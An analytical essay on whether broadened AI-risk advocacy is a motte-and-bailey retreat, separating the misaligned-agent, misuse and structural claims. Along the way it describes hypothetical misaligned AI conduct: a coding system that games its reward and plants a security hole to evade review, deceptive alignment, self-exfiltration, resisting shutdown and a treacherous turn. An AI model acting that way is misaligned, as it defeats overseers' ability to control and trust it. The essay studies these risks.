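# The motte-and-bailey charge against broadened AI risk arguments

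## The accusation and the claims it concerns

The motte-and-bailey charge against AI risk arguments is that people who warn of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) change their claim when challenged. Critics say these people first warn about machines that develop their own aims and seize control, but when someone objects, they switch to warning about terrorists who misuse AI, or about societies that are harmed by competing over it and depending on it. In a *motte-and-bailey doctrine*, named after a type of medieval castle, people advance a bold claim (the bailey) but defend a more modest one (the motte) when criticized.

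Some advocates now base their case on several dangers together, whereas they or their predecessors based it on rogue machines. This report calls that change *broadening*, and critics see it as a retreat. The advocates reply that their arguments changed as AI systems changed, or that the danger always came from AI's power, whoever directs it.

In an invented example of what the critics have in mind, an advocate of AI regulation warns at a public meeting that AI agents may one day seize control from the people who run them. A critic objects that a system trained to be useful has no reason to want power, and that the scenario is guesswork. The advocate answers that terrorists could use the same systems to make a biological weapon, and asks whether the critic denies that. The critic doesn't, and the meeting moves on. An hour later, the advocate calls for a law barring companies from running a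 more capable agent, even in a sealed laboratory with vetted staff, until someone proves that the agent has no hidden aims.

That law has very little to do with terrorists, who would need access to the system and already can't get it because the laboratory is sealed. The proof would therefore guard only against the agent itself, which is the danger the critic disputed and the advocate never defended. The advocate has used agreement on one claim to support another. Whether real advocates argue this way is a matter of evidence, and weighing that evidence requires distinguishing the claims first.

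### Four claims

- The *misaligned-agent claim*: capable AI systems may pursue aims their developers did not intend and cause a catastrophe by doing so.
- The *misuse claim*: people may use AI deliberately to cause catastrophic harm.
- The *structural claim*: AI may cause catastrophic harm through competition, incentives or dependence, with no single person or system intending it.
- The *umbrella claim*: AI poses a catastrophic risk of some kind, which is true if any of the three claims above is true.

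*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how Google DeepMind means to prevent severe harm from AI, illustrates the misaligned-agent claim with a scenario. Developers train a system to write software. Human programmers review its work, and the system earns reward according to how many of its proposed changes go into use. It learns to pursue getting changes into use, a goal close to writing good code but not the same, and it takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look. The developers grow confident, give it more permissions and watch it less. It then slips in a change with a security hole that later lets it put code into use without review. From that point it is working against its overseers. The harm in the scenario is limited to a lot of bad software. A catastrophe would require a more capable system in charge of something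 more important, and the misaligned-agent claim is that this may well happen.

The misuse claim does not require the system's goals to differ from its user's. Shah and colleagues list, among other cases, an AI system that walks an amateur through obtaining and releasing a dangerous biological agent. The system does what the user asks, and the user intends the deaths that result.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives a structural example. Nuclear deterrence works only while each state can still strike back after an attack. If AI lets one state sift sensor data well enough to track its rival's missile submarines, the rival has reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it loses them, though its motives may be purely defensive. A nuclear war could follow without any AI system malfunctioning or firing a weapon, and without anyone using AI for a purpose they would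 have called malicious.

The umbrella claim is true if any of the three claims beneath it is true. It is therefore at least as probable as the likeliest of them, which makes it the easiest of the four to defend. A minister who thinks rogue agents are science fiction and terrorists are incompetent, but who worries about the submarines, would accept it. So would a biologist who worries only about the amateur with the pathogen. The umbrella claim is also the least useful of the four for drafting a law, because the minister and the biologist would agree on it but fund entirely different things.

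None of the three narrower claims follows from another, and a person can hold several at once. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues for two of them: that misaligned AI agents of general intelligence pose catastrophic risks, and that aligned ones (agents that share our goals) would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. It also argues that the two risks are in tension, because many current techniques for making a system do what people want plausibly make it more useful to people who want to do terrible things. It holds that approaches without this side effect are possible in principle. The paper presents both claims from the abstract onwards and defends each separately, so it doesn't switch between them. A broad case for AI risk therefore isn't by itself a sign of evasion.

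### The misaligned-agent argument, premise by premise

The critics direct the charge at the misaligned-agent claim because they think it is the hardest to defend, and defending it does take several steps. Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, outlined these steps in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), drawing on her reading and on many conversations with people who worry about AI ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Her outline gives three premises about "superhuman" systems, by which she means systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

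1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed. Goal-directed systems are worth money, because their owner can hand over an objective and leave the planning to them. Training may also produce them when nobody set out to. And there are "coherence arguments": a system whose preferences clash has some reason to tidy them up, so that a slightly goal-directed system may become a strongly goal-directed one over time.
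2. If such systems exist, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to point a machine at human goals. Most other goals give a machine reason to control everything it can, and even values close to ours might lead to a future with almost nothing of worth in it. Goals that are ruinous in the end but useful for a while are easy to find, on the other hand: a system that cares only about a company's revenue could serve the company well until it had the means to pursue revenue at everyone's expense. Even with an acceptable goal in hand, developers lack a method for making a system adopt it.
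3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems would be able to take control of it. They might do so quickly, through new technology or through a cycle of self-improvement, or slowly, by gathering money and influence that their greater intelligence lets them win.

The conclusion depends on all three premises, but either route is enough to support the third. The argument can therefore hold without the sudden leap, its most dramatic part, as long as the slow route remains possible.

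Grace wrote the outline to look for holes in it, and a critic would push on the ones she found. On the first premise, she points out that "goal-directed" covers a range, from a thermostat to a machine that always does whatever maximises a single score. The second premise seems to need something fairly near the maximising end. Yet a system could plan all day to increase a retailer's profits without ever trying to seize the world's resources to do it. Buyers might even prefer such a system, much as employers tend to prefer staff who follow the rules over staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw.

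On the second premise, Grace doubts that small differences in values must be ruinous. People's values differ too, and people don't usually call a future shaped by someone else's values a catastrophe. Systems that learn from many examples may also closely match what they learn from. Programs that generate pictures of faces, for example, almost never leave out the nose. The risk depends on how large a difference in values training leaves and how large a difference would be fatal, and nobody has measured either. Grace adds that a gap in an argument may be fillable, and that someone she hasn't read may have filled it. Her list is a reason to want more argument at those points, but it falls well short of a refutation.

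### Accident, misuse and structure

The three-way division of AI risk began as a two-way one. By February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe could describe the split between misuse and accident as the prevailing approach in the field. Misuse meant people employing AI unethically, most clearly out of malice. Accident meant AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended, and the standard example was a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits something. (When each worry entered the literature, and why, is a longer story.)

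They complained that both headings direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the tool or the system that went wrong. Their counterexample was the railways of 1914, where the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. According to one prominent reading of the First World War, which historians still dispute, Europe's interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped turn a crisis into a general war.

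They also discussed a case that looked like a simple accident. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but so might different incentives.

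Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose asking what would have happened if one agent had behaved differently. The older categories of misuse and accident work well enough when a single terrorist or careless engineer makes the difference. If the risk would have stayed about the same, they suggest looking at the structure, as one might ask what made a slope so steep instead of which skier set off the avalanche.

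There is some disagreement about what kind of thing this third heading is. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. Read like that, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can only ask how much incentives contribute to a given danger. This has a consequence for the charge. A company that neglects safety because its rivals do, and so releases a misaligned agent, would be a case for the structural claim and for the misaligned-agent claim together, and an advocate who brings up competition there hasn't changed the subject. (Others object to the accident-misuse split itself, on the ground that negligence fits neither heading, as commenters discuss under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*.)

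Another drawback of the word "accident" was that it grouped the misaligned-agent claim with car crashes. A speaker who called for work on "AI accidents" and meant a machine taking over the world could win agreement from listeners who were thinking of car crashes.

Shah and colleagues sort risks into four areas according to who, if anyone, means harm, because that affects which precautions are needed. In *misuse*, the user is the adversary and acts against the developer's wishes. In *misalignment*, the AI system is the adversary and knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend. In *mistakes*, the system causes harm without realising it, e.g. by overloading a power line that it doesn't know needs repair. *Structural risks* arise among many people, organisations or systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented the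 harm. This scheme splits the older "accident" category into misalignment and mistakes, depending on whether the system knew it was causing harm.

The authors use "knew" broadly. They count a system as knowing about a harm if the reason for the harm lies inside the system or its training, even if the system couldn't put that reason into words. A joke about death told to a user who is at a funeral but hasn't said so is a mistake, because the reason lies outside the system. A loan program that marks down applicants from minority groups is misaligned, and so is a chatbot that praises an argument because the user likes it. Neither is close to a machine that seizes control. A narrower category, *deceptive alignment*, comes closest to the misaligned-agent claim and worries the authors most. In deceptive alignment, a system pursues a long-term goal that differs from what people want, knows that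 it differs, and deliberately takes power away from people to reach it. "Misalignment" can therefore shift between a mild and an alarming sense, much as "accident" did, and flattery in a chatbot is evidence for the misaligned-agent claim only with much further argument.

The authors acknowledge that their four areas of risk overlap and don't cover every risk. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers, which would be both misuse and misalignment. They also set aside two areas, mistakes and structural risks, because they think that ordinary safety engineering should deal with most mistakes and that structural risks tend to need new norms or institutions that a developer can't supply.

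The measures proposed for the two remaining areas, misuse and misalignment, differ in aim but overlap in method. Those against misuse are meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors by training the model to refuse, vetting its users and guarding it against theft. Those against misalignment involve supervising training more closely and then treating the finished system as an untrusted insider. Both plans include monitoring and restrictions on access. A fair amount of policy therefore doesn't depend on which claim is right, and an advocate who moves between claims while asking only for better monitoring does little damage. The problem in the invented exchange arose from a demand that the risk of misuse could not justify.

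### The castle and the doctrine

*The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (Shackel, 2005) introduced the motte-and-bailey castle to philosophy as a metaphor for a way of arguing. A motte is a mound topped by a stone tower, which is dark and damp but very hard to capture. Around it lies the bailey, pleasant land protected by a ditch. Defenders can hold the ditch against a few raiders. Under serious attack, they withdraw to the tower until the attackers give up, then return to the land, which is the reason for having the castle. Shackel saw the same pattern in postmodernist writing about truth and knowledge. Writers made exciting claims they could barely defend, retreated to dull, safe ones when a critic challenged them, and returned to the exciting claims once the critic had left.

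He calls it a "doctrine", a word he uses for either a single belief or a whole body of beliefs. Others soon began calling it a motte-and-bailey *fallacy*, and in 2014 he corrected them on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. A fallacy is a bad argument, one whose premises fail to support its conclusion, whereas a doctrine is a set of propositions and so isn't an argument at all. The doctrine does make fallacies easy to commit. The crudest infers the bailey straight from the motte, and subtler versions present support for the safe claim as support for the exciting one.

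Shackel also distinguishes the doctrine from equivocation, which is using one expression in two senses where the argument requires a single sense. Some motte-and-bailey doctrines do rely on equivocation. For example, "Morality is socially constructed" sounds like a denial that anything is really right or wrong, until the speaker explains that "morality" meant only our beliefs about right and wrong, which of course have a social history. He calls such ambiguous sentences "Troll's Truisms". But people can also move from bailey to motte by clearly asserting a different proposition.

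Both forms are possible in the AI case. The advocate at the public meeting didn't equivocate, because "agents may seize control" and "terrorists could use AI" plainly mean different things. If the advocate had instead said "AI is a catastrophic risk", meaning rogue agents, and then defended it by citing terrorists, the umbrella claim would have worked much like a Troll's Truism. This second form is arguably harder to catch, because the advocate appears to defend the same sentence throughout.

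The fit with Shackel's original cases isn't perfect, though. His mottes are dull truths that nobody cares to argue for in their own right. The claim that someone may use AI to kill a great many people is neither dull nor obviously true, and some people plainly do care about it in its own right. Half of the plan by Shah and colleagues, for example, is about misuse. The charge has less force against people who work on misuse for its own sake than against advocates who mention terrorists only when someone asks about rogue agents.

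People accused of the manoeuvre had replied that one person made the bold claim and another defended the modest one. The Practical Ethics post accepts this defence against a charge of fallacy, since nobody commits a fallacy when two strangers each supply half of an argument. It rejects the defence when the charge is against a doctrine, because people who declare their adherence to the same doctrine share responsibility for it, and some of them can make the bold claim while others protect it by defending the modest one. A commenter under *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* gives the example of Finnish parties' youth wings, which often say more radical things than the parent parties would, and suspects that this is partly deliberate.

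That example works because everyone knows a youth wing belongs to its party, whereas people who warn about AI don't belong to a single organisation. A biosecurity researcher who has never believed in rogue agents may well accept the umbrella claim, and this may lend some respectability to people who do believe in them, but she has not endorsed the bailey. If accepting the umbrella claim made her answerable for the bailey, the minister with her submarines would be answerable too, as would nearly everyone with a serious worry about AI. To support the charge against a group, a critic needs to identify people who profess the whole body of claims, including the misaligned-agent claim, and who let others' work on misuse stand in for a defence of it.

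The blogger Scott Alexander brought the idea to a much larger audience. Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, from November 2014, describes someone who makes a bold statement, is challenged, insists that they only ever meant something obvious, and returns to the bold statement once the challenger has gone. In an example close to the present dispute, some people predicted a technological "singularity" with certainty, arguing that the word just means a time when technology has become unimaginably different and that nobody would deny such a time may come. The rest of the time, he observes, they used the word for one specific scenario, an explosion of machine intelligence, which is far less certain.

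He also warns against the opposite error, "weak-manning", in which a critic treats the least defensible claim made by anyone on the other side as the whole position. When both terms are available, each side can accuse the other indefinitely. An advocate of broadening can say that the critic keeps attacking the claim about rogue agents because the other claims are too strong to attack, and the critic can reply that the advocate keeps changing the subject because that claim is too weak to defend. The remedy in Slate Star Codex is to drop the contested word and debate a specific proposition, so that any change of topic should be obvious. This is good advice for debates about "AI risk", which can mean any of the four claims above.

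In both the paper and the later post, Shackel writes that diagnosing a philosophical doctrine as a motte-and-bailey doctrine is "invariably fatal" to it. This is too strong. How well someone can defend a claim depends on what they know and who is attacking, so a better-prepared advocate may be able to hold a claim that another has to abandon. We also can't tell whether a proposition is false just by looking at it. And nearly any theory that is still growing has a firm core surrounded by bolder conjecture, so few research programmes would survive their first decade if that structure were fatal.

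The problem is going back and forth between claims over the course of an argument, which he says keeps such a doctrine alive. If the advocate at the public meeting had given up on rogue agents after the critic's objection and asked only for tighter control over who may use the most capable systems, that would have been a reasonable concession. It would also have been fair to return to the bailey an hour later with a proper answer on why a useful system might come to seek power. The charge applies if the advocate brings back the proposed law with no new argument for it. Even then, the misaligned-agent claim might be true, but the advocate would have given no one in the room a reason to believe it.

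## The case that the broadening is a retreat

Few people have published the charge in this exact form. Most accusations of motte-and-bailey in online arguments about AI concern other pairs of claims. The most direct statement about rogue agents and misuse is John David Pressman's essay *Varieties of Doom* (2025). Pressman, who has trained AI agents, begins with "p(doom)", the probability someone assigns to an AI catastrophe. He sometimes put his own at 12% in private, but he came to distrust the question. He says "doom" covers seven outcomes, and people switch between them in a "seven way motte-and-bailey" that makes them seem to agree more than they do. He thinks the switching serves political purposes, though he isn't sure people do it consciously.

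### Seven kinds of doom

Five of the seven outcomes matter here. Machines might wipe us out and succeed us, as a new species fairly like us in temperament. Or a "paperclipper" might take over, meaning a system that searches very hard for ways to meet a badly specified goal and ends up filling the universe with something worthless. Both of these fall under the misaligned-agent claim. Pressman takes the term "recipe for ruin" from Michael Nielsen for a technology, not yet discovered, that could destroy civilisation. He thinks the likeliest kind is biological, and this is mostly the misuse claim. The remaining two are structural. People may lose their purpose because machines do everything better, including keeping them company, or states may let their populations dwindle because machine soldiers and workers cost less than human ones. (The other two outcomes, losing the hope of a future without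 death and ending up tortured by an AI, play little part in the dispute.)

The dwindling population shows why it matters which outcome an advocate has in mind. That outcome requires only cheap weapons and cheap labour, not superhuman intelligence, so Pressman thinks it could happen even under a treaty banning superintelligence. If an advocate counted it towards p(doom) and then proposed the treaty, the treaty would be the wrong remedy for that part of the risk.

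He makes his version of the charge when discussing recipes for ruin. A lot of advocacy, he writes, has "silently switched to this threat model" and kept the paperclipper as an unstated background assumption. He understands the switch, because officials already control weapons and so understand the danger, and because the argument needs fewer disputed premises. He even thinks it describes a more likely disaster. But he doubts that it motivates the people who use it, calling it "someone's soldier rather than their motivation". He attributes the concern with bioweapons to people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about rogue superintelligence, and he believes they adopted it to alarm lawmakers.

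Pressman doubts the advocates' sincerity because he thinks their argument proves too much. The internet also spread knowledge that helps with making bioweapons, and it let would-be makers compare notes, yet few people conclude that nobody should have built it. Someone who takes the misuse claim seriously can reply that a capable AI system might correct your mistakes in the laboratory, which a web page doesn't do. Advocates could also sincerely believe a weak argument. It would be more useful to ask them what would change their minds, for example whether they would still want the same ban on AI research if doctors had a cheap treatment for every engineered virus. Any who said yes would be relying on a reason other than viruses, and a critic could fairly ask them to defend it. Pressman doesn't report asking anyone such a question.

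Pressman describes how an advocate might exploit a merged number. The advocate asks an opponent for a p(doom), laughs if it is very low and, if it is something like 5%, asks how the opponent can justify gambling with everyone's lives. An opponent who then declines to support a ban on research looks like a monster. Pressman compares this to asking someone in 1900 about the greenhouse effect. The respondent puts the chance of doom at 20%. The questioner proposes banning major industrial machinery that emits carbon dioxide until people know how to remove the gas from the air, then banning such machines from homes, then keeping all of them in a state facility where officials could shut them off. The respondent rejects each proposal and ends up looking like a maniac who would play Russian roulette with the planet.

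This is a good analogy against inferring a ban from a probability alone. Greenhouse gases do their damage by building up over decades, so a society has time to cut back gradually. If the danger were a machine that might kill everyone the first time someone switched it on, the same 20% would make a ban look sensible. The advocate therefore has to argue for a particular way the harm would happen, which p(doom) leaves out. However, the analogy doesn't show that a worried person in 1900 should have done nothing. It also isn't evidence that advocates behave like the questioner, since Pressman wrote the script himself and quotes nobody following it.

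Pressman also keeps the outcomes apart because he would choose differently depending on which one he faced. He imagines two buttons. One pauses AI development for thirty years, with a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills about 95% of people and permanently ends industrial civilisation. The other continues development, with a 10% chance that machines kill everyone. He would continue if the machines went on to build a future worth 70% of the one we might have built, but he would choose the pause if they would be paperclippers. He stipulates these percentages, and many people would refuse to trade humanity for a machine civilisation, however valuable. But the example shows how the same p(doom) can lead to opposite policies.

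A retreat also requires a weak position to retreat from. Pressman puts the chance of a paperclipper below 1%, partly because of a calculation. He asks whether AI successors would have six features that would make their future worth something to us, such as consciousness, care for one another and a capacity for boredom. He gives each feature a probability between 80% and 99%, then multiplies the six chances that a feature is missing and gets about four in ten million, which he admits seems a little extreme. That is the chance that successors would lack all six, assuming the features are independent. A commenter points out that if a future needs all six to be worth much, the relevant figure is the chance of lacking at least one, which is about 54% on Pressman's numbers.

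Neither figure measures the misaligned-agent claim, because a conscious and sociable machine might still kill us. Pressman accepts this, and thinks it quite reasonable to fear that a second intelligent species could drive humanity extinct. So he regards the paperclipper version of the claim as close to hopeless, but the hostile-successor version as a serious possibility. An advocate who drops the first version but keeps the second is still defending the bailey.

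Pressman's psychological claim is harder to assess. He says the outcomes interlock, so that people who stop believing in one shift their anxiety to another, and that this is much of why discussion so rarely changes how worried they are. If their reasons sustained the worry, giving up a reason should reduce it, unless they had found another as good. Somebody could check by asking the same people over several years what they fear and how much. Pressman offers his impression of a community he knows well, which has some value but can't distinguish people who are looking for something else to be anxious about from people who have learned of a new danger.

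At least one forum commenter thinks events are bearing out Pressman's prediction that people would come to focus less on alignment and more on misuse. In the thread, someone who had been arguing that more powerful agents are more dangerous conceded a point, then added that such agents would also tempt people to give orders like "make me money" without getting caught. Another participant replied that this sounded like a social problem for corporate liability and the police to deal with, and that making AI systems easier to aim wouldn't prevent it. The commenter then remarked that alignment and misuse are very different problems, and cited the exchange as support for Pressman's prediction. The thread does show the shift that critics describe, on a very small scale. But the person who raised misuse did so openly, without withdrawing the earlier argument, and the prediction would also come true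 if people had good reasons for changing their focus.

### A warning from inside the field

Six years before Pressman's essay, Richard Ngo, a researcher who himself worried about AI, raised a related concern in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019). He wrote it after a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all kinds of tasks. Ngo was struck by how much the attendees' reasons for concern differed. He had previously thought these reasons were facets of one idea, but now he counted at least six arguments, any of which a person could believe without believing the others. He listed them roughly from most specific to most general, without necessarily endorsing them.

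1. *Maximisers are dangerous.* A superintelligent system will act as if it were maximising some score. Nobody can write down a score that captures human values, and the system will improve too fast for anyone to correct it. This last step relies on the *discontinuity assumption*, that one AI system will jump suddenly far ahead of people and of all other systems.
2. *Target loading.* Developers don't know how to give a system even a well-chosen goal. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, and people want a great many other things.
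3. *Prosaic alignment.* AI systems that need no new insight into intelligence come to run the most important companies. Competition punishes anyone who slows down to align them, and eventually their decisions are too complex for people to correct.
4. *Human safety.* Nobody, however altruistic, could hold absolute power over vast stretches of time without their values becoming distorted, so an AI that faithfully carries out one person's values isn't enough.
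5. *Misuse and vulnerabilities.* Even perfectly obedient AI could invent terrible weapons or keep a dictatorship in power indefinitely. Ngo refers here to Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, that some discoverable technology would, by default, let someone devastate civilisation.
6. *Large impacts.* AGI will change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, so it is worth trying to influence how that goes. A stronger version says that AGI will make humans the second most intelligent species and that the most intelligent one will end up in control.

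Having several arguments for a conclusion normally makes it more likely, but Ngo thought their quality mattered much more than their number, since weak arguments are easy to make up. He wrote that it is "a warning sign for motivated cognition" (reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants) when a field's conclusions stay the same while the reasons for them change. He thought the danger was greater when people regard the belief as socially important. But he called the proliferation of arguments only weak evidence against their quality, and gave a reason to doubt even that.

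The reason was a comparison he credits to his colleague Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have worried that someone would use one deliberately, that one would go off by accident, that the chain reaction would be much larger than expected, or that the weapons would destabilise politics. An anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s might have been as divided about its reasons as AI safety was in 2019, and its overall concern would still have been justified. This is a fair defence of a mixed movement, but it doesn't justify every demand the movement might make. Someone who wanted to stop a single test in an empty desert, for fear of a runaway chain reaction, would have needed good evidence about chain reactions, and evidence that governments might bomb cities wouldn't have helped.

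In the comments, a participant from the field's early days said the warning was unfair to the field's founders because many of the supposedly new arguments were old. Ngo apologised and said he meant the field as a whole. The passage the commenter quoted refers to "your conclusions". The current text refers to a field's conclusions instead, and also calls the evidence weak, which the quoted passage doesn't do.

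Ngo also listed the changes he had in mind. People had become more concerned about target loading. They talked less about AI systems improving themselves and more about what happens as hardware scales up, and more of them expected a gradual transition. They took prosaic alignment more seriously. Critics had attacked the coherence arguments for expecting strongly goal-directed systems. These are all changes in the reasons people gave for the misaligned-agent claim, not a move to misuse, so Ngo's warning applies to the broadening only by extension.

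Ngo offered three possible explanations: newcomers had joined because of the old arguments, disagreed with them and produced their own; some of the original proponents had changed their minds; or people had misread the originals, and only the emphasis had moved. He thought that either of the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Another commenter replied that any important field would have some turnover of this kind, so it should count against the field only if there was more than one would expect. Ngo answered that he had found more than he had thought there was, enough to lower his confidence a little.

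Both are partly right. That much turnover in the arguments is evidence about whether the danger is real only if it would be more likely in one case than the other. People reasoning about a technology that nobody has built will probably revise their arguments a lot either way, so the turnover is weak evidence.

Ngo has since revised his list. In a note added to the post, he treats maximisers, target loading, prosaic alignment and the point about a second species as facets of a single argument. In a later talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, he proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He presented this as a deliberate provocation, which suggests he was not trying to conceal a retreat, though a suspicious reader could still call it the broadening taken to its limit.

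### Broad arguments and broad coalitions

The Effective Altruism Forum post *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance of shaping AI development* is a clearer case of support for one claim being transferred to another. It addresses people who give great weight to the far future, and openly recommends leading with general arguments. It is easier to defend the claim that AI may transform the world this century, and that shaping it is therefore one of our best chances to do good, than any particular story in which machines take over. The post also objects that critics treat doubts about particular stories as refutations of the whole case.

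A commenter agreed that the general argument was the strongest but said that it offers very little guidance on what to do. In the commenter's example, Alice persuades Bob that AGI will have a huge impact, and Bob begins to worry about racial discrimination and military AI. Alice then sets him to work on learning from human feedback, so that AI systems pursue the goals their makers intended, although Bob's own reasons supported campaigning against military uses. The commenter felt that Alice had tricked Bob, and found this very similar to a motte-and-bailey. On reflection, the commenter preferred to say that Alice had told Bob why to care about one thing and what to do about another, without noticing that they differed. The post's author agreed that people convinced by a specific argument should work on the problem it describes.

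Nobody had attacked Alice's view, so she had nothing to retreat from. She still ended up with a volunteer whose reasons for volunteering didn't fit the work he was doing, and an honest person could easily make the same mistake.

Campaigners have more reason to blur the claims, because they need many supporters. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a complaint by Dean W. Ball about the Superintelligence Statement, a public call not to build superintelligence. Ball thought the statement was a prelude to giving global institutions a monopoly over the technology, and he objected that it created a false appearance of consensus for a radical policy. The bailey in his complaint is that policy, and the complaint doesn't concern misuse. The post also quotes a description of "hedge drift", in which someone makes a carefully qualified claim and other people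 drop the qualifications as they repeat it. The original speaker can then stay in the motte while others spread the bailey, without ever switching claims. The author advises anyone seeking agreement on a simple statement to be clear about what the bailey is.

One commenter under the post defends the tactic, arguing that the wisest course for advocates includes "some mild motte-and-bailey", with a broad coalition of people worried about AI as the "battering ram". On television, for example, an advocate might say that many admired people oppose building superintelligence, alongside the statement that a rogue superintelligence might kill us all. The commenter thinks the advocate usually shouldn't spend the audience's attention on explaining that some of those people don't believe the part about everyone dying, but also shouldn't say outright that they do. This is one person's opinion and can't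 tell us how common the tactic is. But the commenter is unusually candid about how it works. Advocates use the reputations of people who may oppose superintelligence for quite different reasons to support a claim those people never made.

Other advocates disagree about such alliances. In another thread, one person reported that most of those he had talked to liked the idea of using other worries about AI as a "force multiplier" for shared policy goals, though he admitted that this was only anecdotal. A second participant feared that the alliances would backfire. *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects suggestions that the book's side simplify its message by also campaigning against AI art and robotic weapons. It argues that a coalition against superintelligence should have room for people with all sorts of views on art and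 drones. The coalition would have a broad membership but be based on the misaligned-agent claim itself.

The accusation is also made in the other direction, against people who work on misuse. One forum commenter says they justify their work by citing terrorists, then talk as if it also dealt with presidents and chief executives who use AI to seize power. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to stop a person who controls the model.

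### What the charge has to show

Shackel's account of the doctrine and the cases above suggest four things that a critic needs to establish.

1. *One person, or a group with a shared doctrine, holds both claims.* Otherwise the critic has only found two people who worry about different things.
2. *The switch comes under criticism.* People who turn to a new danger because it has appeared aren't retreating.
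3. *The bold claim returns without new support.* Otherwise its holders have either conceded it or answered the critic.
4. *Support for the modest claim is credited to the bold one.* The usual sign is a demand that only the bold claim could justify. If nobody makes such a demand, or draws such a conclusion, the switch has gained nothing.

The last of these is an error even when the other three are absent, as the case of Alice and Bob shows. A critic who can prove only the last can point out the bad inference without accusing anyone of retreating.

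The case Ngo describes doesn't satisfy the first condition, because different people may have brought the different arguments. He names Drexler and Shah as having disputed the argument about maximisers, and Hanson and Christiano as having disputed the sudden jump. Some of the emphasis then moved elsewhere, which is roughly what the second condition requires. But the conclusion came with new arguments, which anyone can examine on their merits. On the fourth condition, Ngo complained that people weren't clear about which assumptions their arguments shared, and support could easily drift from one argument to another amid that confusion. He recommended more writing to clear it up. If he was right about motivated cognition, the fault lay in how people reached their beliefs, and they might have reasoned that way without ever dodging an objection.

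Pressman's case is closer to a real motte-and-bailey, because he accuses a recognisable group. MIRI's staff and declared allies do share a doctrine, although "MIRI-cluster people" is loose enough to include many who don't. It is harder to find the criticism that would have made them retreat. Without it, a silent switch sounds like gradual drift, but it seems reasonable to count the disbelief that advocates expected from lawmakers as criticism.

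The third condition causes him more trouble. On his account, advocates never return to the paperclipper because they never gave it up, and only stopped mentioning it. Yet the people he has in mind mention rogue superintelligence constantly. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the book about it, and the book's website puts the danger at the centre of the campaign. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* also credits MIRI with fairly consistently stating its most extreme demand, which is that governments should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres. Advocates who are frank in a book could still be evasive with lawmakers, but showing that would take evidence from those meetings.

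On the fourth condition, Pressman notes that people often cite recipes for ruin as a main reason against open-source AI (systems that anyone can download and run). That reason fits the demand, because if a system could help someone make a plague, that is a reason not to give it to everybody, whether or not the system has aims of its own. The script about p(doom) would meet the condition, since someone in it uses agreement about any kind of doom to press for a ban on research, but nobody in it is named. A transcript of a real advocate arguing like the invented one at the public meeting would nearly prove the charge against that advocate, but Pressman doesn't cite one.

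## The reply that the arguments changed because AI systems did

Many people who now make a broad case for AI risk would say that they turned to new dangers as these appeared, and never retreated. When the misaligned-agent claim took shape, nobody had built anything like the systems it was about, so its proponents had to guess. They imagined a machine that would far surpass everyone almost overnight, pursue an objective that somebody had written into it, and start out confined to a laboratory. They would argue that the case for worrying about AI had to change because AI developed differently.

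If this reply is true, it answers most of the charge. One can test it by checking whether the arguments changed after the systems did, and whether people who gave up an assumption lost some of the confidence that depended on it.

### Bostrom's argument and its successors

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) spends more than a hundred pages on one path to disaster. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) interviewed Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who had studied that path closely. In his outline, somebody builds a system about as clever as a person. A far cleverer one follows very soon, because the makers can run the first system on more hardware or let it rewrite its own code, and each improvement makes the system better at finding the next. Most goals turn out to be subtly bad when a system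 that capable pursues them. In the stock example, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes money and power to make more, and stops people from switching it off. Garfinkel says the example illustrates how a harmless-looking goal might go wrong, and that nobody offers it as a realistic forecast.

A year before the interview, Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, compared Bostrom's argument with the ones people were using by then. He identified three features of Bostrom's argument: the view that alignment is the source of the danger, the discontinuity assumption, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. The discontinuity assumption supports that conclusion in several ways.

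- One system can gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough to take over the world, only if it is much more powerful than every other system. A rival a few months behind would spoil that.
- Developers can't solve alignment by trial and error if the first serious failure is also the last. With gradual progress, they get smaller failures to learn from.
- In a *treacherous turn*, a system behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong enough to win. Without a jump, weaker systems would presumably try this too early, or deceive people clumsily, and someone would notice.

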